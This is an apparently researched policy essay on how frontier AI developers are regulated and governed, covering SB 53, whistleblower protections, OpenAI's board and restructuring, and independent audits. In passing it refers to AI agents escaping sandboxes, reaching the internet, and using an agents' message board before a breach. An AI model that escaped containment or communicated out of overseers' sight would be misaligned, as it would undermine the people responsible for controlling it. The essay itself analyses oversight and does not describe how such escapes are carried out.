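Whether OpenAI's new procedure is legally binding therefore depends on where the company writes it down. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to meet SB 53 and the European Code of Practice, applies its risk process to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. OpenAI noted at the time that some of its internal practices go beyond legal requirements. The company can drop the rule on safety cases if it is only an internal practice, but if the rule is in the framework, California's Attorney General can enforce it until the company publishes a revision.

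The Superalignment pledge would have been just as hard to enforce. SB 53's ban on misleading statements excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a sincere promise that the company later abandoned would probably not violate it. If OpenAI had put the pledge in a framework, the pledge would have been binding, but the company could have openly cut the share of compute from 20 percent to 5 percent.

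New York and Illinois largely repeat California's list. SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol before training, which might have exposed a risky method earlier, but it had no rule on methods, pace or budgets either. The EU AI Act has no such rule, though its voluntary Code of Practice comes closer. The Code gives transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of a safety measure. It also calls for boards to oversee whether the people managing systemic risk have enough staff, money and computing power, but sets no minimum for these resources.

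### Research below the compute threshold

Researchers usually try a new method on small models first. A company could run 50 experiments of 10^24 operations each, a hundredth of SB 53's compute threshold for a frontier model. The experiments might show that a design with hidden reasoning works well, or that a model can improve its own training code. Even if the company also has a frontier model, SB 53's framework and reporting duties apply only to that model. The EU's research exclusions would probably exempt most of these experiments too.

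Small-scale research also continued during the pauses. OpenAI used it to test safeguards, which is a good reason to allow it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects such research to make up for some of its delay. A pause in large runs can therefore leave the direction of research unchanged.

Small models can do less harm, so a rule could apply only once a company scales up. Before the first frontier run with a new method, the developer might have to report what it learned about monitorability from its experiments. Legislators could add this duty to SB 53 without changing the compute trigger.

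### Funding conditions in the life sciences

The United States has long supervised research that could produce dangerous pathogens, largely through conditions on federal money. Universities and institutes that accept it must review certain experiments and plan how to reduce the risks, and they can lose funding if they don't. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, but it could only ask privately funded researchers to stop. The pause lasted until December 2017.

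In a 2025 executive order, President Trump acknowledged this gap and told officials to develop a strategy for dangerous research that receives no federal funding. If they lacked the authority to carry out the strategy, they were to propose legislation.

Funding conditions work on universities because many laboratories would close without grants, but frontier developers get their money from investors and customers. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News, while the budget of the National Institutes of Health was about $48 billion in 2025. As with security, conditions on government purchases would not bind a company willing to give up those sales.

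Some American biology rules do bind private laboratories. Anyone who holds certain listed pathogens or toxins must register, accept inspections and let the government screen staff. They also need approval before some experiments, such as deliberately making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. Possessing a dangerous material triggers these rules, much as a model triggers SB 53, but the rules restrict which experiments a laboratory may run. Legislators could write a similar rule for AI, but they would first need a list of dangerous methods, and AI researchers agree much less than biologists do about what belongs on such a list.

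### Whether to leave research direction alone

Freedom of inquiry is a strong reason for caution in regulating research, because nobody can predict where a line of research will lead. Training models to reason at length made them more capable, but it also gave monitors a chain of thought to read. If a regulator had banned the method in 2023 as a dangerous advance, developers might have lost one of their best tools for oversight. This supports a presumption against bans, but it is a weaker objection to reporting duties or to limits on the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford.

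Regulators also know less than the companies do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks, and OpenAI is still investigating its results on Astra's monitorability. An official who had to approve training methods would often be guessing. But officials will stay ignorant if companies don't have to tell them anything. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the Act as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and identifies the possible full automation of AI research as a challenge California has yet to meet. At present the Act gathers almost no evidence about the choices that might lead to such automation.

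Companies' most common objection is competition. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a careful company that waits may fall behind. As with security standards, a rule that applied to every competitor would solve this problem within the United States. OpenAI wants shared standards for the same reason. It proposes capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would let developers pass the first threshold only if they could still monitor their models adequately.

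A domestic rule doesn't bind foreign developers. If an American company had a four-month lead over a foreign rival and had to wait 60 days in each of two generations, it could lose the whole lead, assuming the two otherwise advanced at the same speed. That would be a serious problem if the rival is less careful, and it is a reason to keep waits short and exempt safety work until other countries accept similar limits. The risk of losing a lead is a poor argument against confidential reports on methods and spending, which would take staff time but wouldn't delay a training run.

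## Safety culture and the protection of whistleblowers

A company's safety culture is the shared habits that determine whether people report problems and whether managers act on them. International nuclear experts began using the term in 1986, in their review of the Chernobyl disaster, because the reactor's faulty design did not fully explain why its operators had disabled safety systems during a test. Aviation has a related idea called "just culture", which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes as a culture in which people can report problems without retaliation. For example, a pilot who misheard an instruction and flew at the wrong altitude can report the mistake to NASA's confidential reporting system. If the pilot does so within ten days and the error was not deliberate, the Federal Aviation Administration will usually waive the penalty. This helps the agency learn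 about mistakes that other pilots may be making too.

Culture differs from written policy and from formal governance, such as boards and committees. Suppose a developer's policy lets any engineer halt a training run, and a committee reviews every halt. If the last engineer who halted a run missed a promotion, colleagues will probably let the next suspicious run continue, even though the policy and the committee still exist.

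Fear is only one reason warnings get lost. No published account suggests that anyone at OpenAI was afraid to mention the agents' message board before the Hugging Face breach, but word of it didn't reach the leaders who restarted the tests. The company may have lacked the habit of passing odd findings to people who could stop the work.

### How to measure a culture

The cheapest way to measure safety culture is a survey that asks staff whether they feel safe raising concerns. Employees who doubt that the survey is anonymous will answer cautiously, and managers whose bonuses depend on the score may coach their teams on how to answer. A team can also score well because everyone who used to complain has left.

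Reporting rates are harder to interpret. If one developer's staff file 200 safety reports a year and another's file 10, the first company may have more problems or more candid employees. It helps to compare the reports with problems discovered in other ways. If monitors detect 20 sandbox escapes in a year and staff had already reported 15 of them, people are noticing problems and speaking up. If staff had reported only one, they are missing problems or not reporting them. Managers can manipulate reporting rates too, by demanding a quota of trivial reports or by rewarding teams for a quarter without incidents.

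Interviews can reveal why people stay silent, but they take time, and a company may choose who talks to the interviewer. An inspector can instead pick an old warning and trace who received it, what they did and how long they took. This is probably the hardest measure to fake, since the company doesn't know in advance which warning the inspector will pick. But staff who expect inspections may stop writing things down.

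### Ratings of AI developers

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, three of which concern culture. One researcher scored the governance criteria, including these three, and two others checked the results. Eight companies scored 10 percent or less on risk culture in daily work. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 percent, for commitments such as regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk.

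On "speak-up culture", Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90 percent. Both promised anonymous channels, and Anthropic also promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. G42's score deserves some caution because SaferAI, the organization behind the study, helped write G42's framework. OpenAI scored 25 percent because it mentioned a whistleblower policy in its framework but did not promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

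These scores rate documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its documents say. Elon Musk's company xAI scored 50 percent for "tone from the top", partly for writing in its framework that it "seriously considers safety and security", which any company could write. In the same framework, xAI promised to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them.

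The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to observing behavior. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, collected public evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and five of them also answered its survey. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence, and each graded the areas they knew. In governance and accountability, where three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while the other four companies, including xAI, failed.

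Meta is the index's clearest example of a company whose culture is worse than its whistleblowing policy. Reviewers found the policy reasonable but lowered Meta's grade because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases. In 2025, for instance, Meta obtained an arbitration order that stopped a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir, which criticized the company. Most of the book was not about AI, but a Meta researcher considering whether to speak up would still have noticed the order.

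xAI's framework scored 75 percent for speak-up culture in one study, but the company failed on governance in the index. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the index also covers company structure, but they show that a written commitment reveals little.

The Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies tell it for the index, and it admits that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. Its reviewers disagreed about companies with no known whistleblowers. Some saw little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. That absence is weak evidence, since a company may have no known whistleblowers because its staff are afraid to speak up. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the French developer Mistral, which came last overall, objected that the method doesn't suit companies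 that release open models. That objection is fair for some of the safety tests, but it doesn't justify having no published whistleblower policy.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that spring, and said the equity at risk was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

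Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI such powers, some of which he had signed. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

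Altman's defense was weaker than it sounded, because the threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out. The secrecy clause made this worse because outsiders who noticed that few former employees criticized OpenAI could not know that the company had made criticism so expensive.

On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

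The signatories asked companies to stop using contracts or threats to employees' equity to prevent criticism about risks, and to create anonymous channels for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted a culture of open criticism that would let staff discuss risks in public while protecting trade secrets. Most controversially, they asked companies not to punish employees who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. A company could reasonably worry that an employee would misjudge a danger and publish something useful to thieves. But if employees had no last resort, a company could ignore every internal warning without consequence.

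OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns later that year. By June 2026, only two of the nine companies in the index, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published a whistleblower policy. Meta and Google DeepMind had disclosed some details or related policies. Employees can learn from the published policies how to submit a concern, but even the best policies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating reports and for checking whether the system works.

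### The resignations of February 2026

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit over about a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in an open letter that the organization constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, but he did not accuse it of a specific violation. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, said in The New York Times that she had left over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

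These resignations are ambiguous evidence about safety culture. They suggest that some well-informed people no longer believed they could change their companies from the inside. But both researchers criticized their employers under their own names, which OpenAI's old agreements would have made very costly.

A disputed dismissal is even harder to judge from outside. The index's reviewers counted it against OpenAI that the company had allegedly fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who, according to The Wall Street Journal, had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Only someone with access to the company's records and witnesses could settle such a dispute, so the burden of proof matters a great deal in court.

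### Whom SB 53 protects

In AGORA's text of SB 53, the ban on retaliation protects only "covered employees", the staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who tests models for dangerous capabilities clearly qualifies. An engineer who works on training speed and finds falsified test results probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor.

A covered employee may report catastrophic dangers or violations of the Act, and needs only reasonable cause, so the employee doesn't have to be right. The protection applies to reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but not to reports to journalists.

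The remedies are fairly strong. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten colleagues into silence, and can make the company pay a winning employee's legal fees. Large developers must also provide an internal reporting channel. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing through that channel is not entitled to see the quarterly report about the accusation.

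These rules also cover more models than the rest of the Act. The Labor Code definitions refer to "foundation models" of any size, so once a company is a frontier developer, its safety staff can report a danger from a model below the compute threshold.

Employees outside the safety teams must rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of suspected illegality. Suppose a developer's framework promises to keep test agents off the internet, and an engineer on another team finds that they have reached it. Breaking the framework violates SB 53, so the engineer can safely tell the Attorney General. If the framework promises only "appropriate" isolation, it is less clear that the company has broken any law, so a vague framework leaves staff with less they can safely report.

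SB 53 would have outlawed only part of what OpenAI did in 2024. The Act prohibits a developer from using a contract to stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. It does not prohibit a developer from asking departing staff to promise not to criticize it in public, if the agreement leaves them free to make protected reports. Sharma's open letter would not have been a protected report.

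### New York, Illinois, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labor law provides much of the missing protection. It protects all employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger involves no violation of law. An engineer outside the safety teams may therefore have better protection in New York than in California. Illinois's AI Act largely follows California's, and the state's general Whistleblower Act has also covered reports of such dangers since January 2025.

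Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to violations of the Act. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees. It sometimes protects people who go to the press, for example if officials ignored an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. But it doesn't cover dangerous practices that break no law. If the AI Act doesn't apply to a model that a company never releases, an employee who sees careless use of that model may have no breach to report.

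US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It has no compute threshold, so it would also cover staff at a laboratory that was careless with a small but dangerous model, even if the laboratory had no frontier model.

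| Law | Who can report | What they can report | Protection for going to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk; violations of the Act | No |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | Suspected violations of law | No |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Suspected violations of law; substantial and specific danger to the public | No |
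| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers, contractors, applicants, shareholders | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | In some cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees, former employees, contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | No |

If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection could win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, but he is less sure of this than of support for stronger security.

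### Whether protecting reporters changes a culture

Whistleblower laws take effect after something has gone wrong inside the company. *Call on AI companies: publish your whistleblowing policies* cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, where three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter internally. So in most of these cases, managers had a chance to fix the problem but didn't satisfy the person who raised it. The figures don't show how often internal reporting works, because employees whose managers listened had no reason to go to the Commission.

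The law can still change habits if managers think an ignored warning may reach the Attorney General. SB 53's quarterly reports may help too, since directors who have received a warning can't later claim they never heard of it. But a manager who only wants to avoid trouble might tell fewer people about problems. There is little evidence yet on which reaction is more common at AI developers. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly anonymized summary of covered employees' reports, but a low number of reports could mean that staff have few concerns or that they are afraid to report them.

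Aviation goes further by protecting people who report their own mistakes. SB 53 doesn't clearly do this. If an engineer leaves a sandbox open to the internet and then reports it, the company can't punish the engineer for the report, but it can still punish them for the mistake if it proves it would have done so anyway. Many of the most useful reports come from the people who made the mistake, and they have the strongest reason to keep quiet.

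### What the nuclear regulator requires

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted a policy statement on safety culture in 2011. The statement defines safety culture as the core values and behaviors that result when leaders and individuals commit to putting safety above competing goals. It lists nine traits of a good safety culture, including a questioning attitude and an environment in which people feel free to raise concerns.

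The statement describes what the Commission expects of operators, but it is not a regulation, so inspectors cannot penalize a plant for falling short of it. The binding rules are narrower. The NRC has long forbidden operators to retaliate against workers who raise safety concerns, and has required them to find and correct faults promptly. Its inspectors work at the plants every day and ask staff whether they feel able to speak up.

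The NRC can demand more after a serious failure. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor. Only a thin inner lining still held back the cooling water. Investigators concluded that managers had put production ahead of safety. The plant stayed shut for two years. When the NRC allowed it to restart, the agency ordered yearly independent assessments of its safety culture for five years.

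The case shows that regulators can make a company examine its culture and can keep a dangerous plant closed until managers make changes, but they cannot order employees to be candid. Regulators can also miss the problem, as the NRC did while corrosion grew for years at a plant where its own inspectors worked. California's Attorney General has much weaker tools, with no inspectors inside AI companies and no license to withhold.

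SB 53 does not include safety culture among the ten matters a framework must address. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, however, asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". The signs it suggests include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people actually use.

### The risk of paperwork

Critics of such rules argue that companies will turn them into paperwork. A company can buy a training course, run a survey and write a report praising its culture while engineers who delay a launch still lose their bonuses. Once a law requires a certain survey score, managers will try to raise the score instead of improving the culture. The paperwork may also do harm if directors take it as proof that all is well, or if it takes up the time of the few people who look for problems.

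This is a good reason not to write "have a strong safety culture" into a statute, but a weaker objection to rules about particular events. An official could ask a developer to list the ten most serious internal warnings of the past year, with the date of each, the person who decided what to do and the result. The official could then speak privately to the employees who raised them. A company could still leave out an embarrassing warning, but the employee who wrote it might tell the official.

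## Corporate governance and outside checks

An employee's warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. For a frontier developer, the most important corporate governance questions are who can stop a project, who can remove that person, and who verifies what the company says about itself.

Suppose a developer gives its head of safety a veto over releases. If the chief executive can dismiss her at will, the veto lasts only as long as the chief executive tolerates it. The veto is stronger if only independent directors can dismiss her, but those directors also need a source of information other than the executives they supervise.

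### The OpenAI board and Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board controlled. The directors could dismiss the chief executive at any time and did not answer to investors. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors used that power to remove Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but they gave no examples.

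Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The episode is strong evidence that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive can have little effect when the staff and the main investor side with him. It is weaker evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous project. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. The directors also weakened their position by explaining so little. One of them, Helen Toner,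 later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board also lacked reliable information.

### Conditions from Delaware and California

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI first proposed restructuring its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' profits. The nonprofit would have lost control of the business. According to the critics' group Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit would have become a separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety.

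Two state officials, Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, objected, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Their conditions appear in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The nonprofit's board appoints the new company's directors and can remove them.
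- When those directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
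- OpenAI must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, and must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission.

Senior managers must also be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and either side can take a dispute over the memorandum to court in San Francisco.

These conditions specify who can stop a release much more precisely than any of the AI statutes do, but they leave several gaps. The nonprofit had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, were not on the company's board. The rest may serve on both boards, so most of the people who can remove the company's directors could be those same directors.

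The committee's power over internal use is also unclear. It oversees both development and deployment, but the strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release, and a model that only employees use has not been released. The memorandum also gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, which might cover internal use, but a separate contract sets out how that right works.

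The nonprofit's control depends on a special class of stock, which its own board can give up. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen considers this control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the business. The directors arguably tried to do so in 2023, but the outcome supports his doubts.

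The attorneys general obtained these conditions without relying on an AI law. Delaware's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's Attorney General supervises charitable assets held in the state. Neither power depends on whether OpenAI trains models or how much compute it uses to train them.

But this route was available only because OpenAI was a charity and needed the officials not to oppose its plan. The officials had no similar leverage over Google, Meta or xAI. Anthropic set up a trust in 2023 as its own check. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and would gradually gain the right to elect most of its directors. However, a large enough majority of stockholders could change that arrangement without the trustees' consent, and no attorney general supervises the trust as a charity.

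### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. A rewritten version took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) report that the company dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work.

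The best argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company does little good if its competitors carry on, and a company shouldn't make a promise it expects to break. But a pledge that applies only to a company with a clear lead doesn't apply in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic decided in November to postpone pretraining by at least six weeks, which shows that it was still willing to wait, but it chose the timing and length of the delay itself.

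SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic changed its scaling policy. Whether the Act's rules on changing a framework applied depends on which document contained the pledge. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with the Act, and that framework described the scaling policy as voluntary. If the pledge was only in the voluntary policy, the rules did not apply, and Anthropic could drop the pledge without giving anyone a reason.

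If the pledge had been in the statutory framework, Anthropic would have had to publish the new text and a justification by March 26. AGORA's text of the Act does not define an adequate justification, so "our competitors are not pausing" would probably be enough. The Act also sets no minimum content that would have required Anthropic to make or keep the pledge.

Another problem is that the public could be reading rules that a developer no longer follows during the 30-day period. A developer could change its framework on March 1, begin a training run on March 2 that the old version prohibited, and publish the new version on March 31. The Attorney General could argue that leaving the old version online was a misleading statement about compliance, but the developer could reply that the Act expressly allows it 30 days.

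### Governance under SB 53

The Act's governance clause requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", meaning the other matters in the framework, such as risk assessment and security. The clause therefore treats governance as a way to carry out the company's plan, and does not address who can stop a project that the plan allows.

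It doesn't require a board committee, a named safety officer or protection for that officer against dismissal. A company whose chief executive alone approves every release could comply by describing that arrangement accurately. New York and Illinois have similar clauses.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. For example, if a company announces that its safety committee reviewed a new model, but the committee has not met for six months, the Attorney General could seek a penalty. But someone would first have to discover that the committee had not met, and SB 53 sets up no regular inspections or audits that would reveal this.

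### What a model evaluation leaves out

Developers already hire outsiders such as METR and Apollo Research to test whether their models can, for example, write a working cyberattack or deceive a user. These tests don't show whether staff stopped a test after an alert, whether a former contractor's password still works, or whether directors saw the results before approving a release. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that outside checks on developers extend to governance, organizational controls or compliance with safety frameworks.

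An internal audit function is a team, usually inside the company, that examines these matters and reports to the board rather than to the executives whose work it checks. Such teams are standard in banks and publicly traded companies. The head of the team proposes an audit plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that a safety committee will review every release. An internal auditor could list the year's releases and ask for the minutes of each review. The auditor would check that the committee had met before the release and seen the test results, and could then ask members whether they had felt able to refuse approval. The auditor would report to the board every release made without following the procedure.

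Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. They consider model audits the most expensive, because these require scarce specialists, and expect the results to go out of date fastest as people find new ways around safeguards. Governance audits cost less and stay valid longer, because auditors can use established methods and companies change their committees less often than their models. By one estimate they cite, developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases.

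In 2023, an internal audit team could have given OpenAI's directors information that did not come through Altman. But such a team can't do much if directors ignore its findings, and the public usually doesn't see those findings. Gomez and colleagues also note that independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders, and that giving auditors access to code and logs creates a security risk.

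None of the state laws requires an internal audit function. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closer, because signatories must assign responsibility for checking how well they manage systemic risk and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories can choose employees or outsiders to do the checking.

### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois requires a yearly outside audit from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the audits examine model risks and mitigations, while Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits the audit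 to the Act's section on safety frameworks. DLA Piper's reading is the most convincing because it quotes the audit clause. Under that reading, an auditor would check whether the company had tested its models as promised, but would not have to test them again.

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment" of the senior people responsible for carrying out the framework. This goes further than SB 53's governance clause, because an outsider must examine whether those people have real authority. An auditor might find that executives had overruled the head of safety on four of the last five releases. The public could learn a good deal from that finding, even if the framework allowed executives to overrule the head of safety.

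The Act's independence rules are fairly strict. According to Crowell & Moring, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor needs technical expertise in frontier model safety. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no settled standards exist for judging whether a frontier developer manages catastrophic risk well. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that, unlike familiar financial or privacy audits, these audits involve judgments about model safety and whether the company's precautions work.

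Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency. DLA Piper notes that the developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to it. The developer therefore decides, at least at first, how much of a critical finding officials see.

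Companies may also try to keep criticism out of the audit report. Cooley warns clients that an audit could give regulators a "roadmap" to their weaknesses and become evidence against them in court. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but it could lead a company to investigate its worst problems through its lawyers and give the auditor a more favorable account. The auditor's right to see all necessary material limits this, though privilege may restrict what material counts as available.

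A developer cannot easily avoid Illinois's audit by complying with a weaker federal rule. According to WSGR Data Advisor, Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own rules only if that standard also matches the state's audit and risk-assessment requirements. California and New York accept a federal substitute only for incident reporting.

### California's rules for auditors

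On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI companies. Neither requires a developer to undergo an audit.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets these organizations charge market rates to the companies they assess, but prohibits payment that depends on the result. The agency must also create procedures to suspend or remove an organization for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor security.

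*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, accurately calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. The law explicitly makes these assessments optional, but it gives developers a modest reason to seek one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed a standard identified under the law. A good audit can therefore help a developer's defense, but it does not decide the case.

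The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers or conducts a covered AI audit must register with the state, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People will be able to report registered auditors for misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove them. The first Illinois audits will begin a year before this registry is required.

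Legislators weakened one of AB 1405's rules on auditor independence. Earlier versions would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The digest of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favorable report and apply for a job at the company a few days later. In American financial auditing, by contrast, an accounting firm generally cannot audit a listed company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year.

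DLA Piper reports that other governments are considering similar arrangements. Virginia has told officials to study verification organizations, and two members of Congress from different parties have drafted a bill that would have the federal government license these organizations and require large developers to hire them.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for longer than a yearly auditor does, so they can watch staff make decisions, while the auditor sees mostly records of past ones. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on September 12, 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

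An embedded evaluator might have asked why OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of June 27, weeks before anyone outside the company knew about it. The usefulness of such evaluators will depend on details that each company controls, including which meetings they can attend, what they can publish and who can end their contracts. An AI company can restrict the access of evaluators it has invited just when they find something serious, whereas the largest American banks can't ask the examiners who work inside them to leave. Evaluators who spend years alongside the same engineers may also start to share the company's assumptions, which has been a worry with resident bank examiners.

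On September 29, President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press and Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). These measures apply to each signatory as a whole, regardless of the size of its models. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

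The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported. A signatory would not break any law merely by failing to appoint an auditor. Falsely claiming to have appointed one could violate SB 53, which prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The accord's promises would also become enforceable in California if a company copied them into its framework.

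### Paper compliance and immature standards

Critics argue that rules built on company-written plans and paid auditors will produce good documents but little else. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reports that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years. It also believes there is no private market yet for independent assurance of AI companies. It therefore wants the government to set the standards and do the checking at first, and to hand work to approved private firms only as they become capable.

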